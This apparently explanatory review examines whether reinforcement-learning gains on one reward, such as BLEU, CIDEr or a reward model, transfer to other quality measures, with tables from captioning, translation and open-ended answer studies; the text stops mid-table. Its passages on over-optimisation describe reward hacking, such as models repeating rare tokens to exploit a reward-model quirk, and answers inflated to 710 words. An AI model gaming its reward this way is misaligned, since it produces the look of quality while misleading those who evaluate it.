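# Do gains on one reward carry over to other measures of text quality? Transfer and over-optimisation in reinforcement learning of language models

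## Training text generators on a reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. Engineers first train the model to imitate human text. The model predicts the next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the token the human wrote more probable. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model writes whole texts, a procedure gives each one a score (the reward), and the algorithm makes high-scoring texts more likely. The reward might be the number of words that a translation shares with a human one, or a second model's grade for helpfulness.

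People who run this training usually use the score as a stand-in for the quality of captions, translations, summaries or answers, so they also check the results with other measures. Sometimes those measures improve too, even though they had no part in the training, and sometimes they get worse while the trained measure keeps rising. Researchers disagree about why each outcome happens and what determines which one occurs.

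### The training loop

Training a model to imitate human text leaves two gaps between training and use. First, the model always continues human-written text during training but continues its own in use, so an early mistake can throw off everything after it (exposure bias). Second, the training objective concerns single tokens, whereas people judge a caption or a translation as a whole, often with a score that has no usable gradient, such as a count of matching words, which changes in jumps. Reinforcement learning addresses both gaps. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) sets out the method for a system that describes photographs.

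The system takes in a photograph and samples a caption word by word. Only the complete caption earns a reward, one number for the whole sentence. The algorithm, REINFORCE, compares that number with a baseline and changes the parameters in this direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p_\theta}\big[\,(r(w)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(w)\,\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $p_\theta(w)$ is the probability that the model gives to text $w$, $r(w)$ is the reward and $b$ is the baseline. The last factor is the direction of parameter change that makes $w$ more probable. If the baseline is 0.6, a caption with a reward of 0.8 moves the parameters in that direction with weight +0.2, and a caption with a reward of 0.5 moves them in the opposite direction with weight −0.1. The reward is only a multiplier, so the method doesn't need its gradient,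 and any procedure that returns a number can be used as the reward.

Subtracting the baseline $b$ reduces noise in the gradient estimate without biasing it, provided that $b$ does not depend on the sampled text. The baseline's expected contribution is $b$ times the gradient of the total probability of all texts, which is zero because that total is always 1. Rennie and colleagues set the baseline to the reward of the caption their system would produce in normal use, when it picks the most likely word at each step, so only samples that scored higher than this caption gained probability. Because only sampled texts are scored, training can act directly only on texts the model already sometimes writes.

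Two later algorithms dominate work on large language models, and both keep the same basic idea. According to a chapter summary from the publisher Manning, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) reuses each batch of samples for several updates and clips the update so that no single step moves the model too far. It usually also trains a second network, the value function, which predicts the reward to come from a partly written text and so provides a baseline for each token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops that network. It samples several texts for the same prompt and scores each against the group, typically by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. With rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the update makes the last text more likely and the first less likely, while the middle two have no effect. If all four texts receive the same reward, the model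 learns nothing from them.

### The penalty on KL divergence

Most modern training adds a brake. The algorithm keeps a frozen copy of the starting model (the model as it was before reinforcement learning, also known as the reference policy) and subtracts a charge from the reward:

$$r'(w)=r(w)-\beta\,\log\frac{p_\theta(w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)}$$

The average of the logarithm over the texts that the trained model writes is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. The penalty is about 2.3β for a text that training has made ten times as probable. *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2023) traces this penalty through early work on training from human preferences, including InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

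The penalty does not depend on text quality, so it is the same for a tenfold change towards better text as for a tenfold change towards nonsense. It makes sense as a precaution only because the reward is probably more reliable on text that resembles the starting model's. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert goes further and claims that a higher penalty gives less over-optimisation at the same KL distance, though the model may need more training steps to reach that distance. This is an empirical claim that the formula alone can't settle.

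### What the reward can be

The oldest rewards for text compare the generated text with references, which people wrote for the same input. BLEU, from machine translation, measures precision, the share of n-grams (word sequences, usually one to four words long) in the generated text that also occur in a reference. It caps the credit for repeated words, takes the geometric mean of the precisions for the four lengths and penalises texts that are too short. ROUGE, from summarisation, mainly measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the generated text. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between.

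Lin, in *ROUGE*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The reference is "police killed the gunman", which has three two-word sequences.

| Candidate | ROUGE-2 (two-word sequences) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| the gunman kill police | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| the gunman police killed | 2/3 | 0.50 |

ROUGE-2 gives the first candidate the same score as the second, which reverses the meaning, and scores the scrambled third above both. Training on ROUGE-2 would therefore push a model towards the scrambled sentence, and training on ROUGE-L towards the sensible one.

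METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, designed to repair weaknesses in BLEU, matches words by exact form, then by stem, then by synonym. It weights recall nine times as heavily as precision and takes off up to half the score when the matching words fall into scattered chunks. "Police kill the gunman" gets about 0.99, because "kill" and "killed" share a stem. The same sentence gets a BLEU of exactly zero: it has no three-word sequence in common with the reference, and one zero wipes out a geometric mean. (BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, not single sentences.)

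CIDEr comes from image captioning. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, weight each n-gram by its rarity, so that a phrase found in the references for every image gets zero weight, and then average the generated caption's similarity to many human captions of the same image. Basic CIDEr sometimes gave higher scores to long sentences that repeated words likely to match the references, so they also published CIDEr-D, which penalises a mismatch in length, caps the credit for repetition and no longer treats different forms of a word as equal. Rennie and colleagues used CIDEr-D as their reward.

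Researchers built these metrics largely to compare systems. Training is a harder use because it requires ranking several outputs for the same input correctly. Banerjee and Lavie report that METEOR's scores correlated with human judgement at 0.964 for whole Chinese-to-English systems, but at 0.331 for individual sentences. Vedantam and colleagues asked people which of two captions was more like the captions other people had written. When one of the two described the wrong photograph, BLEU agreed with the human choice in 97.7% of pairs. When two machines had described the same photograph, which is the case closest to what training compares, BLEU agreed in 63.6% of pairs and CIDEr in 72.2%, against 50% expected by chance. Even a metric that always agreed with these choices would measure only resemblance to typical human captions, which, as Vedantam and colleagues point out, is often not what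 people like best.

A model can still learn from a weak reward signal because training runs for thousands or even millions of batches, according to the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and random errors average out over that many. Errors in a consistent direction remain, and the model can learn them as easily as anything else.

Learned metrics replace the fixed formula with a model trained on human ratings, so a good paraphrase can score well without sharing words with the reference. Reward models do something similar for open-ended requests. People, or another model, pick the better of two responses, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. In the usual formulation, the predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to the other depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%,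 and if one response scores 2 points higher, the probability that a rater prefers it is about 88%.

Another option is to prompt a language model to act as a judge. The judge often uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and marks each criterion as met or not met. A judge used this way is also called a verifier. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for naming the likely cause and 2 for plain language. An answer that advises urgent care in plain language but doesn't name the likely cause would score 7 out of 10.

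### Metrics and reward models as one kind of object

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, October 2025) argues that the split between reward models and evaluation metrics is mostly academic habit. Both score texts in a way meant to track human judgement, and both pick up spurious correlations, such as a preference for long or confident answers. Yet the two research communities rarely cite each other. In a sample of up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to the other.

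Gehrmann supports the argument with two small experiments. The first tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on a benchmark designed for reward models, where the task is to pick the better of two translations in hard cases. It was right 86% of the time for English into Chinese, against 80% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, but only 59% of the time for Chinese into English, against 77%. The second experiment tested whether a summary's content came from its source article. A model trained specifically for this task beat every language-model judge, with a correlation with human labels of 0.59 against at most 0.50. The judges in both experiments are now old, so these margins may not hold. Another finding may last longer. Two of the strongest judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other in 89% of cases, compared with 73% agreement among human raters.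 Gehrmann infers that the two judges rely on similar features of the text, which would make a second judge's approval weaker evidence than it seems.

Gehrmann doesn't want the fields to merge, though, because of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If everyone trained on the same scorers they used for evaluation, nothing would be left to catch the errors. Whether a scorer is a reward or a metric therefore depends on how an experiment uses it, not on how it is built. The same ROUGE formula can be the target in one study and the check in another.

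### Reward, check and goal

Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise a score, called the training reward. For a model that summarises news, the reward might be the share of a reference summary's words that the model's summary contains. If the reference is "The council voted 5–4 to close the library in March" and the model writes "The council voted 5–4 to close the library in May", the model's summary scores 0.9. "Councillors narrowly chose to shut the library this spring" is true but scores 0.3. A held-out metric is a measure used only to check the result. If that metric is a judge that grades readability, the May summary gets full marks. The target quality is what the designers want, which here is a summary that is accurate, complete and readable. The May summary falls short because it would lead readers to expect the library to be open in April.

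A text can therefore score high on two metrics and still be bad. Transfer means that training on one reward raises a different, held-out metric. The target quality may not have risen with it, and checking usually takes more work than computing a score because it requires careful human reading or some trusted substitute. Franceschelli and Musolesi note that when a model is trained on the standard test metric, that metric can no longer serve as an independent check, and a new one is needed.

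Researchers use the term over-optimisation when the training reward keeps rising while the target quality falls. They often call the reward a proxy because it stands in for the target quality but measures it imperfectly. Many cases of over-optimisation result from reward hacking, in which the model gains reward by exploiting flaws in the measure instead of writing better text. Lambert mentions models that repeated rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gave them high scores.

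Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new ones, by the same measure. An over-optimised model may do just as well on new examples by the measure it trained on, but its score no longer reflects progress towards the goal. Testing on new prompts therefore exposes overfitting but can miss over-optimisation, which takes a different measure to detect. The two can also occur together, because a reward model may overfit the human preferences it learned from, and the language model may then exploit the resulting errors on every prompt.

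There are four competing explanations for why gains on one reward carry over to other measures. The measures may partly reflect the same underlying quality, so text that truly improves on one tends to improve on the others. Reinforcement learning may only bring out writing that the starting model could already produce. Several measures may give higher scores for the same superficial features, even though the text is no better. Or transfer and degradation may be stages of one process, in which early training improves most measures together and later training exploits errors in the reward.

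## The view that metrics share a common quality

On the view that metrics share a common quality, training raises one metric mostly by producing better text, which then scores higher on the others too. For example, a caption that names the right objects in a fluent sentence will usually share words with the captions people wrote for the same photograph, however those words are counted.

A small model makes the claim easier to test:

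$$m_i(w)=a_i\,q(w)+e_i(w)$$

Here $m_i(w)$ is the score of text $w$ on metric $i$, $q(w)$ is the quality that the metrics share, $a_i$ is a positive number for how strongly metric $i$ responds to $q$, and $e_i(w)$ is everything specific to that metric, such as METEOR's credit for synonyms. Training can raise $m_i$ by raising $q$, which raises the other metrics too, or by raising $e_i$, which doesn't help them and may hurt them. On this view, the gains come mostly from $q$.

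Correlations between metrics on existing texts can't settle whether this view is right. Pupils who are good at algebra tend to be good at geometry, but a month of algebra drills may do nothing for their geometry. The useful evidence comes from experiments that change only the reward. If the view is right, held-out metrics should rise whichever sensible metric serves as the reward, and the metric that tracks quality most closely should raise the others most. Human readers, who don't apply any of the formulas, should also prefer the texts produced after this training. A reward unrelated to the text should improve none of these measures.

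### Four rewards for one captioning system

Rennie and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2016, on a system that is primitive by today's standards. Their starting model had learned by imitation from 113,287 photographs with five human captions each. They trained it separately on four metrics and scored each result on all four, using 5,000 other photographs. (BLEU-4 is the usual form of BLEU.)

| Trained on | CIDEr | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
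|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 90.9 | 24.1 | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| Nothing, with beam search | 94.0 | 25.2 | 52.6 | 29.6 |
| CIDEr | 106.3 | 25.5 | 54.3 | 31.9 |
| METEOR | 80.5 | 25.9 | 51.3 | 25.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 24.5 | 55.4 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 94.4 | 24.6 | 53.9 | 33.2 |

The CIDEr row matches what this view predicts. Training on CIDEr raised CIDEr from 90.9 to 106.3, BLEU-4 from 28.6 to 31.9, ROUGE-L from 52.3 to 54.3 and METEOR from 24.1 to 25.5. Each of the last three gains was between 65% and 78% of the gain from training directly on that metric. Rennie and colleagues also tried training on several metrics at once and couldn't beat the overall result of training on CIDEr alone.

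Training on BLEU or ROUGE-L also raised all four metrics, though less evenly. ROUGE-L training added 6.8 points of CIDEr, but neither reward added more than 0.5 points of METEOR. Beam search can raise scores without changing the model's parameters. Instead of committing to the most likely word at each step, it keeps the few most likely partial captions and continues them all. Beam search alone raised METEOR by 1.1 points, more than BLEU or ROUGE-L training did, and CIDEr by 3.1, nearly as much as the 3.5 from BLEU training. It added nothing to the model trained on CIDEr. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from the model settling on captions it could already write. This fits the view that the starting model supplies the gain at least as well as it fits the view that metrics share a common quality.

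Training on METEOR raised METEOR by 1.8 points but lowered CIDEr by 10.4, BLEU-4 by 3.3 and ROUGE-L by 1.0. Random variation between runs is too small to explain this. When Rennie and colleagues repeated CIDEr training four times on a different captioning model, the CIDEr scores had a standard deviation of 0.3. In the formula, METEOR must have risen mainly through $e_i$. Yet METEOR rose under every other reward, so gains transferred to METEOR but not from it, perhaps because METEOR gives so much weight to recall.

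Even the CIDEr row does not show what the metrics share. All four compare a caption with the same five human captions, so they would rise together if the model learned only to sound more like those. Rennie and colleagues show captions for a photograph of a blue boat at the side of a building, chosen to be unlike the training data. Before CIDEr training, an ensemble of the simple systems in the table described parked bicycles. Afterwards, it described a statue of a man on a bike, and its average probability per word rose from about 37% to 69%. A stronger type of system named the boat only after training. This is one picture, but it shows that training can raise the probability a model assigns to its caption without making the caption true.

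### Rewards that compare meanings

A reward that works differently from the held-out metric gives a harder test. In 2019 two groups tried rewards that compare sentences by meaning instead of by shared words. In *Beyond BLEU*, Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) represented each sentence as a 300-dimensional vector, the average of the vectors for its word pieces, and measured the cosine similarity between the translation's vector and the reference's. They learned the word-piece vectors from 16.8 million paraphrase pairs. On its own this reward led the model to write long sentences with repeated words, so they added a penalty for any mismatch in length and called the result SIMILE.

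Their training method, minimum risk training, is closely related to reinforcement learning. It takes eight candidate translations and shifts probability towards those with higher scores. They trained four systems that translate into English, and translators then rated 200 sentences per language from 0 to 5 for how well each conveyed the reference's meaning.

| Source language | BLEU at start | BLEU after BLEU training | BLEU after SIMILE training | Human rating at start | Rating after BLEU training | Rating after SIMILE training |
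|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 27.52 | 27.92 | 28.56 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Czech | 17.02 | 17.38 | 17.60 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Russian | 17.92 | 17.97 | 18.44 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 14.47 | 15.10 | 15.47 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

In all four languages, SIMILE training raised BLEU more than BLEU training did. This supports the view strongly, because in the captioning table every metric rose most under its own reward. Wieting and colleagues attribute the result to SIMILE's partial credit. When they compared pairs of candidate translations, BLEU gave both the same score about 15% of the time and SIMILE about 1% of the time, and a tie provides no training signal. BLEU can also rank the worse translation higher. For the reference "All that stuff sure does take a toll", it scored "None of this takes a toll" above a clumsy but correct version.

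The human ratings improved less consistently than the automatic scores. Most are near 1, which on this scale means the right topic with the wrong meaning. BLEU training raised BLEU in every language, but the average rating dropped slightly in three. SIMILE training raised the rating in three languages, but only the Russian gain over the starting model was statistically significant. In Turkish, the rating fell from 0.98 to 0.78 after SIMILE training, although BLEU rose by a full point and sentence similarity rose more than in any other language. The Turkish system had begun to repeat itself. Wieting and colleagues suspect that SIMILE needs a starting model of some minimum quality, and the Turkish one was the weakest.

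In *Transfer Reward Learning for Policy Gradient-Based Text Generation*, O'Neill and Bollegala (2019) applied the idea to image captions. One of their rewards came from InferSent, a sentence model that they tuned on human ratings of how similar two sentences are. On MSCOCO, a collection of about 164,000 photographs, training on this reward raised every held-out metric: CIDEr from 84.0 to 105.7, METEOR from 23.5 to 27.2, and ROUGE-L from 50.3 to 54.3. On Flickr30k, which has 30,000 photographs, it raised BLEU-4 from 26.9 to 28.7 but lowered ROUGE-L from 31.5 to 29.3. O'Neill and Bollegala attribute the drop to freer wording, but that doesn't explain the rise in BLEU-4. Since the same reward raised ROUGE-L on one dataset and lowered it on the other, transfer depends on more than which two metrics are involved. The study included no human ratings of caption quality.

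Modern language models give a similar picture. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, to translate between English and Chinese, using GRPO and no KL penalty. They rewarded BLEU, COMETKiwi (a learned metric that needs no reference) or the sum of the two. XCOMET, another learned metric, played no part in training. These are the results from English into Chinese:

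| Model and reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, starting model | 15.90 | 52.05 | 67.13 |
| 3B, BLEU | 33.70 | 60.58 | 65.67 |
| 3B, COMETKiwi | 24.32 | 69.75 | 76.92 |
| 3B, both | 36.27 | 65.05 | 72.10 |
| 7B, starting model | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| 7B, BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| 7B, COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| 7B, both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

In the runs with a single reward, counting both directions of translation, the metrics that weren't the reward rose in seven of eight cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and in four of eight for the 7-billion one. Training on COMETKiwi raised the small model's BLEU from 15.9 to 24.3 but cut the larger model's from 31.1 to 23.1. A model that starts as weak as the small one probably makes errors that every metric penalises, which makes a shared quality easy to improve. Once those errors are gone, a change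 that raises one metric can lower another. Still, at both sizes and in both directions, adding COMETKiwi to the reward gave higher BLEU than training on BLEU alone, which favours the view that metrics share a common quality.

Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that combined two learned translation metrics, a word-overlap metric, a grader for natural phrasing and a general reward model, rather than relying on a single measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that, in Tibetan–Chinese translation, a model trained with a meaning-based reward scored lower on BLEU than a strong supervised model, and attributes this to a mismatch between BLEU and real quality. But a language-model judge also preferred the supervised model's translations, by 59.2% to 33.5%, so both measures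 ranked that model higher in this comparison.

### BLEU as a reward for open-ended answers

For captions and translations, the references determine most of the content. Open-ended requests are a harder case for the view, because two good answers may share few phrases. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found that BLEU helps predict which answers people prefer. They took 889 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' replies, and had other language models write reference answers. They then counted how often the answer with the higher BLEU score was the one the user had chosen.

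| Scorer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

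The introduction of *BLEUBERI* gives 75.6% for the largest reward model. Length alone gets more than halfway from chance to the best reward model's score, which makes it an obvious confounder. BLEU scores nine points higher than length alone if the references are good, but lower if the reference is a tiny model's answer. Gemini's references did less well than Claude's, probably because they were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, against 1.6 times for Claude's. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where correct solutions can look quite different from one another.

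Combining the 8-billion-parameter reward model's score with BLEU against a single Claude reference gave better agreement than either score alone. This improvement is expected if both scores measure one quality and make partly different errors, because averaging them should cancel some of the errors.

Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 training prompts from a public collection that includes reference answers, about 45% written by people and the rest by models such as ChatGPT. They kept the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU. They then trained the model with GRPO, sampling eight answers per prompt and using BLEU against the reference as the reward. Other runs replaced BLEU with the smaller reward model or, as a control, a random number between 0 and 1. In supervised runs, they trained the model to imitate the references directly. They used GPT-4.1-mini to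 judge the answers on four benchmarks of user requests, and the table gives the averages.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

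For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the BLEU reward added 10.3 points and the random reward added 1.0, so the gain came from information in the reward and not from running GRPO. The judge doesn't count shared word sequences, so this is better evidence for a common quality than the captioning table, where all the metrics used the same references. The BLEU reward also raised the score on creative tasks, which have no single right answer, from 51.3 to 66.7, compared with 67.2 for the reward model.

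Supervised training on the same references, with as many update steps as GRPO, reached 45.8, slightly above BLEU. Much of what BLEU training taught therefore seems to have been in the references. The choice of references also had a large effect. In smaller runs on 1,000 prompts, the collection's own references gave 45.3 and Claude's gave 42.4, but Gemini's gave 34.6, almost the same as the starting score. BLEU with Gemini's references had agreed with users 69.5% of the time, but that was evidently not enough to make it a useful reward, perhaps because training capped answers at 512 tokens and Gemini's references were so long. The choice of prompts mattered as well. The 1,000 prompts with the lowest initial BLEU gave 45.3, a random 1,000 gave 40.7 and an easy 1,000 gave 33.4.

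The other models gained less. Training with BLEU raised the smaller Qwen's score by 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the reward model, while the random reward lowered it by 4.3. Llama had already been trained to imitate all 50,000 reference answers, and its final scores were between 31.6 and 33.2 with every method. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), a Llama of the same size trained with a reward model scored roughly 13 points higher than the BLEU-trained one on open-ended benchmarks, though the two models differ in more than their rewards.

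Two of Chang and colleagues' co-authors also judged 120 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models trained with BLEU and with the reward model, without knowing which model wrote which. One rated the BLEU model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%, and they agreed only moderately. The comparison suggests that the two rewards give answers of similar quality, but it leaves out the starting model, so it can't show that people noticed an improvement.

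Their factuality test has the same gap. A program split each answer into claims, checked them against web searches, and combined the share of supported claims with their number into a score. The model trained with BLEU scored 89.0 on one set of questions and 54.2 on another, while the model trained with the reward model scored 87.0 and 50.5. The two roughly tied on a third set (60.5 against 60.7). BLEU training also beat one-pass supervised training on all three sets. So an overlap reward can do well on a measure of truth, at least relative to other ways of training. But when asked about the world's oldest living person, all three trained models named Kane Tanaka, and each gave a different wrong birth date.

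### When the references are worse than the model

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, June 2025), which shares an author with *BLEUBERI*, reported a less encouraging result. The team used GRPO with four rewards, one at a time. Two were older reference metrics, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, the second of which compares numerical representations of words in context. The third was PrefBERT, the team's own 150-million-parameter model, trained on 19,000 rated examples to grade an answer against a reference. The fourth was a 3-billion-parameter reward model that uses no reference. GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5, and four of the co-authors rated answers to 150 of the prompts without seeing the models' names.

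| Training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Rated 4 or 5 by humans | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 38% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 42% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 41% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 51% | 258 |
| Larger reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 32% | 710 |
| Supervised | 2.59 | 1.93 | 13% | 146 |

GPT-4 rated the model lower after training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore than before. The drop was far larger for a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose rating fell from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and to 2.47 with BERTScore. Human raters scored models trained on these two older metrics slightly above the starting model but below the one trained with PrefBERT. The size of the gap with PrefBERT is unclear, because its overall human rating of 3.36 is lower than its rating on each of the three datasets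 it combines (3.5 to 3.6).

The choice of metric can't be the main reason the two studies differ, because both used BERTScore. Chang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on it and reached 44.2, about as good as the result from training on BLEU. Differences in the starting models and the references are more likely explanations.

| | Chang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
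| Starting model | Qwen before instruction training; Llama after brief supervised training | Qwen after full instruction training |
| References | Human-written answers and output of models such as ChatGPT | Reddit answers, output of an older OpenAI model, web documents |
| Prompts | 5,000 with the lowest initial BLEU | About 29,500, not selected for difficulty |
| Effect of imitating the references | 7B model improves from 34.3 to 40.0 | 3B model drops from 3.59 to 2.59 |

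The last row is the most informative because imitating references moves a model towards them, so the supervised runs show roughly whether the references were better than what the model already wrote. They were better in Chang and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues started from models that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, and casual Reddit answers were worse than what those models already wrote. Li and colleagues blame such data for the supervised model's vague, shallow answers. In that case, a metric that measures closeness to a reference rewards movement towards worse answers.

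ROUGE-L also rose by only 0.05 over the course of training, so the experiment gives little evidence of what a large gain would have done. PrefBERT makes the result harder to interpret, because it used the same references and the model trained with it improved. PrefBERT had learned from graded answers, so it may respond to signs of a good answer that the reference lacks.

### Results that a shared quality leaves unexplained

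These two studies suggest a narrower version of the view. Metrics that compare a text with a reference all measure closeness to that reference, and training a model to get closer improves its text only if the reference is better than what the model already writes and the model can learn to write that way. This accounts for the losses in GPT-4's ratings when ROUGE-L and BERTScore were the rewards, and probably for the failure with Gemini's references.

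The view that metrics share a common quality doesn't explain the METEOR result in the captioning table. All four rewards used the same captions and the same starting model, but only training on METEOR made the other metrics fall. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) found this pattern more widely in spoken question answering. The study trained one model separately on BLEU, several forms of ROUGE, and METEOR. Each reward gave the best result on its own metric but usually lowered the others, and BLEU gave the best average.

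The view also predicts that the metric closest to human judgement will make the best reward, but the evidence for this is poor. When Wieting and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings of individual translations, METEOR had the highest correlation on both test sets (0.589 and 0.572, against 0.536 and 0.500 for BLEU). Those figures are for translation rather than captioning, but they give no reason to expect METEOR to be the one reward that lowers scores on the other metrics. In the study by Li and colleagues, the larger reward model had learned directly from human preferences, and GPT-4 rated the answers from the model trained with it highest among the trained models. People rated those answers well below the starting model's, largely because they ran to 710 words. Wieting and colleagues also cite a 2010 study of older translation systems in which the best metrics for training weren't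 always the best for evaluation. If the metrics mostly measured one shared quality, the metric that tracked it best should have been the best for both.

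## The view that the starting model supplies the gain

On this view, reinforcement learning teaches the model little and mostly makes it more likely to produce text it could already write. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its samples and spreads the other 60% over many different wrong answers. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy on that question rises from 40% to 100%, although training has added no new knowledge. Every metric that scores the correct answer above the wrong ones also rises, whichever metric was used as the reward.

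This view has some support. Beam search matched some of the captioning gains without any training, and reinforcement learning can reward only texts that the model samples.

The strongest version of the view predicts that a reward that carries no information about quality should still produce much of the same gain, as long as the starting model's most likely texts are better than its average ones.

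### A constant reward in machine translation

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this prediction on a system that translated German into English. The starting model scored 30.31 BLEU. They trained it further with REINFORCE, using a reward based on BLEU. For each partial translation, they sampled several ways of finishing the sentence and averaged the scores. BLEU rose to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a constant reward of 1, BLEU rose to 30.72. Several other reward functions gave scores between 30.73 and 30.84.

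Training had also made the output distributions more peaked. Entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, fell from an average of 3.45 to 2.82 under the BLEU reward. Choshen and colleagues suspect that this change, rather than the reward, produced much of the improvement.

A constant reward can still change a model. If a model gives token A a probability of 60% and token B 40%, and both earn a reward of 1, drawing A raises A's internal score by 0.4 units and drawing B lowers it by 0.6. Because A is drawn 60% of the time, these changes cancel on average. In a real run they never cancel exactly, and each draw makes the drawn token more likely to be drawn again. Over many steps, chance alone moves the model towards certainty, usually about a token it already favoured.

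Choshen and colleagues also simulated how much an informative reward could raise the probability of a good token. They used a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and gave the best token a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were most likely at the start 1, and all others 0. Within 100,000 steps, the best token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. In the real translation system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the correct token ranked fourth or lower about half the time. These results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly corrects errors where the correct token already ranked just below the model's first choice.

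A gain of 0.4 BLEU is small, however, and the starting model had already learned from the same collection of texts, so training on the BLEU reward may have had little left to improve. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, checked this by training two German-to-English systems on the same set of translated talks. One system had already learned from those talks, while the other had learned from a different collection. The last column shows how much training raised the average probability of the most likely token.

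| Training | BLEU, familiar texts | BLEU, unfamiliar texts | Sharpening, unfamiliar texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.49 | 19.74 | – |
| None, with beam search | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 33.53 | 19.74 | 115% |
| BLEU reward | 33.84 | 22.34 | 89% |
| BLEU reward minus a running average | 34.20 | 24.31 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 34.52 | 26.98 | 104% |

On unfamiliar texts, training with the constant reward sharpened the model more than training with any BLEU reward, but it didn't improve the score. The translations got worse during training, so the score in the table is presumably that of the starting model. At a tenth of the learning rate, training with the constant reward raised the score by 0.09 BLEU. Sharpening alone therefore can't explain the gains of 2.6 to 7.2 points from the informative rewards.

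The older account fits the results on familiar texts better. There, beam search alone beat ordinary training on BLEU, and no method gained much more than a point. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also concede that all of these methods would fail from a random start, because the model would never sample a translation that earned any reward.

The second study contradicted one of the original arguments. Choshen and colleagues had found that learning stopped when they subtracted a baseline to bring the expected reward to zero, and took this as a sign that the reward wasn't driving the improvement. Kiegeland and Kreutzer subtracted a running average of the reward and gained two BLEU points more on unfamiliar texts than without it. Both groups measured their results only in BLEU, so their experiments don't show whether a gain would carry over to a different kind of metric.

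### Random and false rewards in mathematics

The most striking evidence for this view comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. They kept the training questions but replaced the usual reward for correct answers with increasingly poor substitutes. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems on which it had scored 49.4% before this training.

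| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
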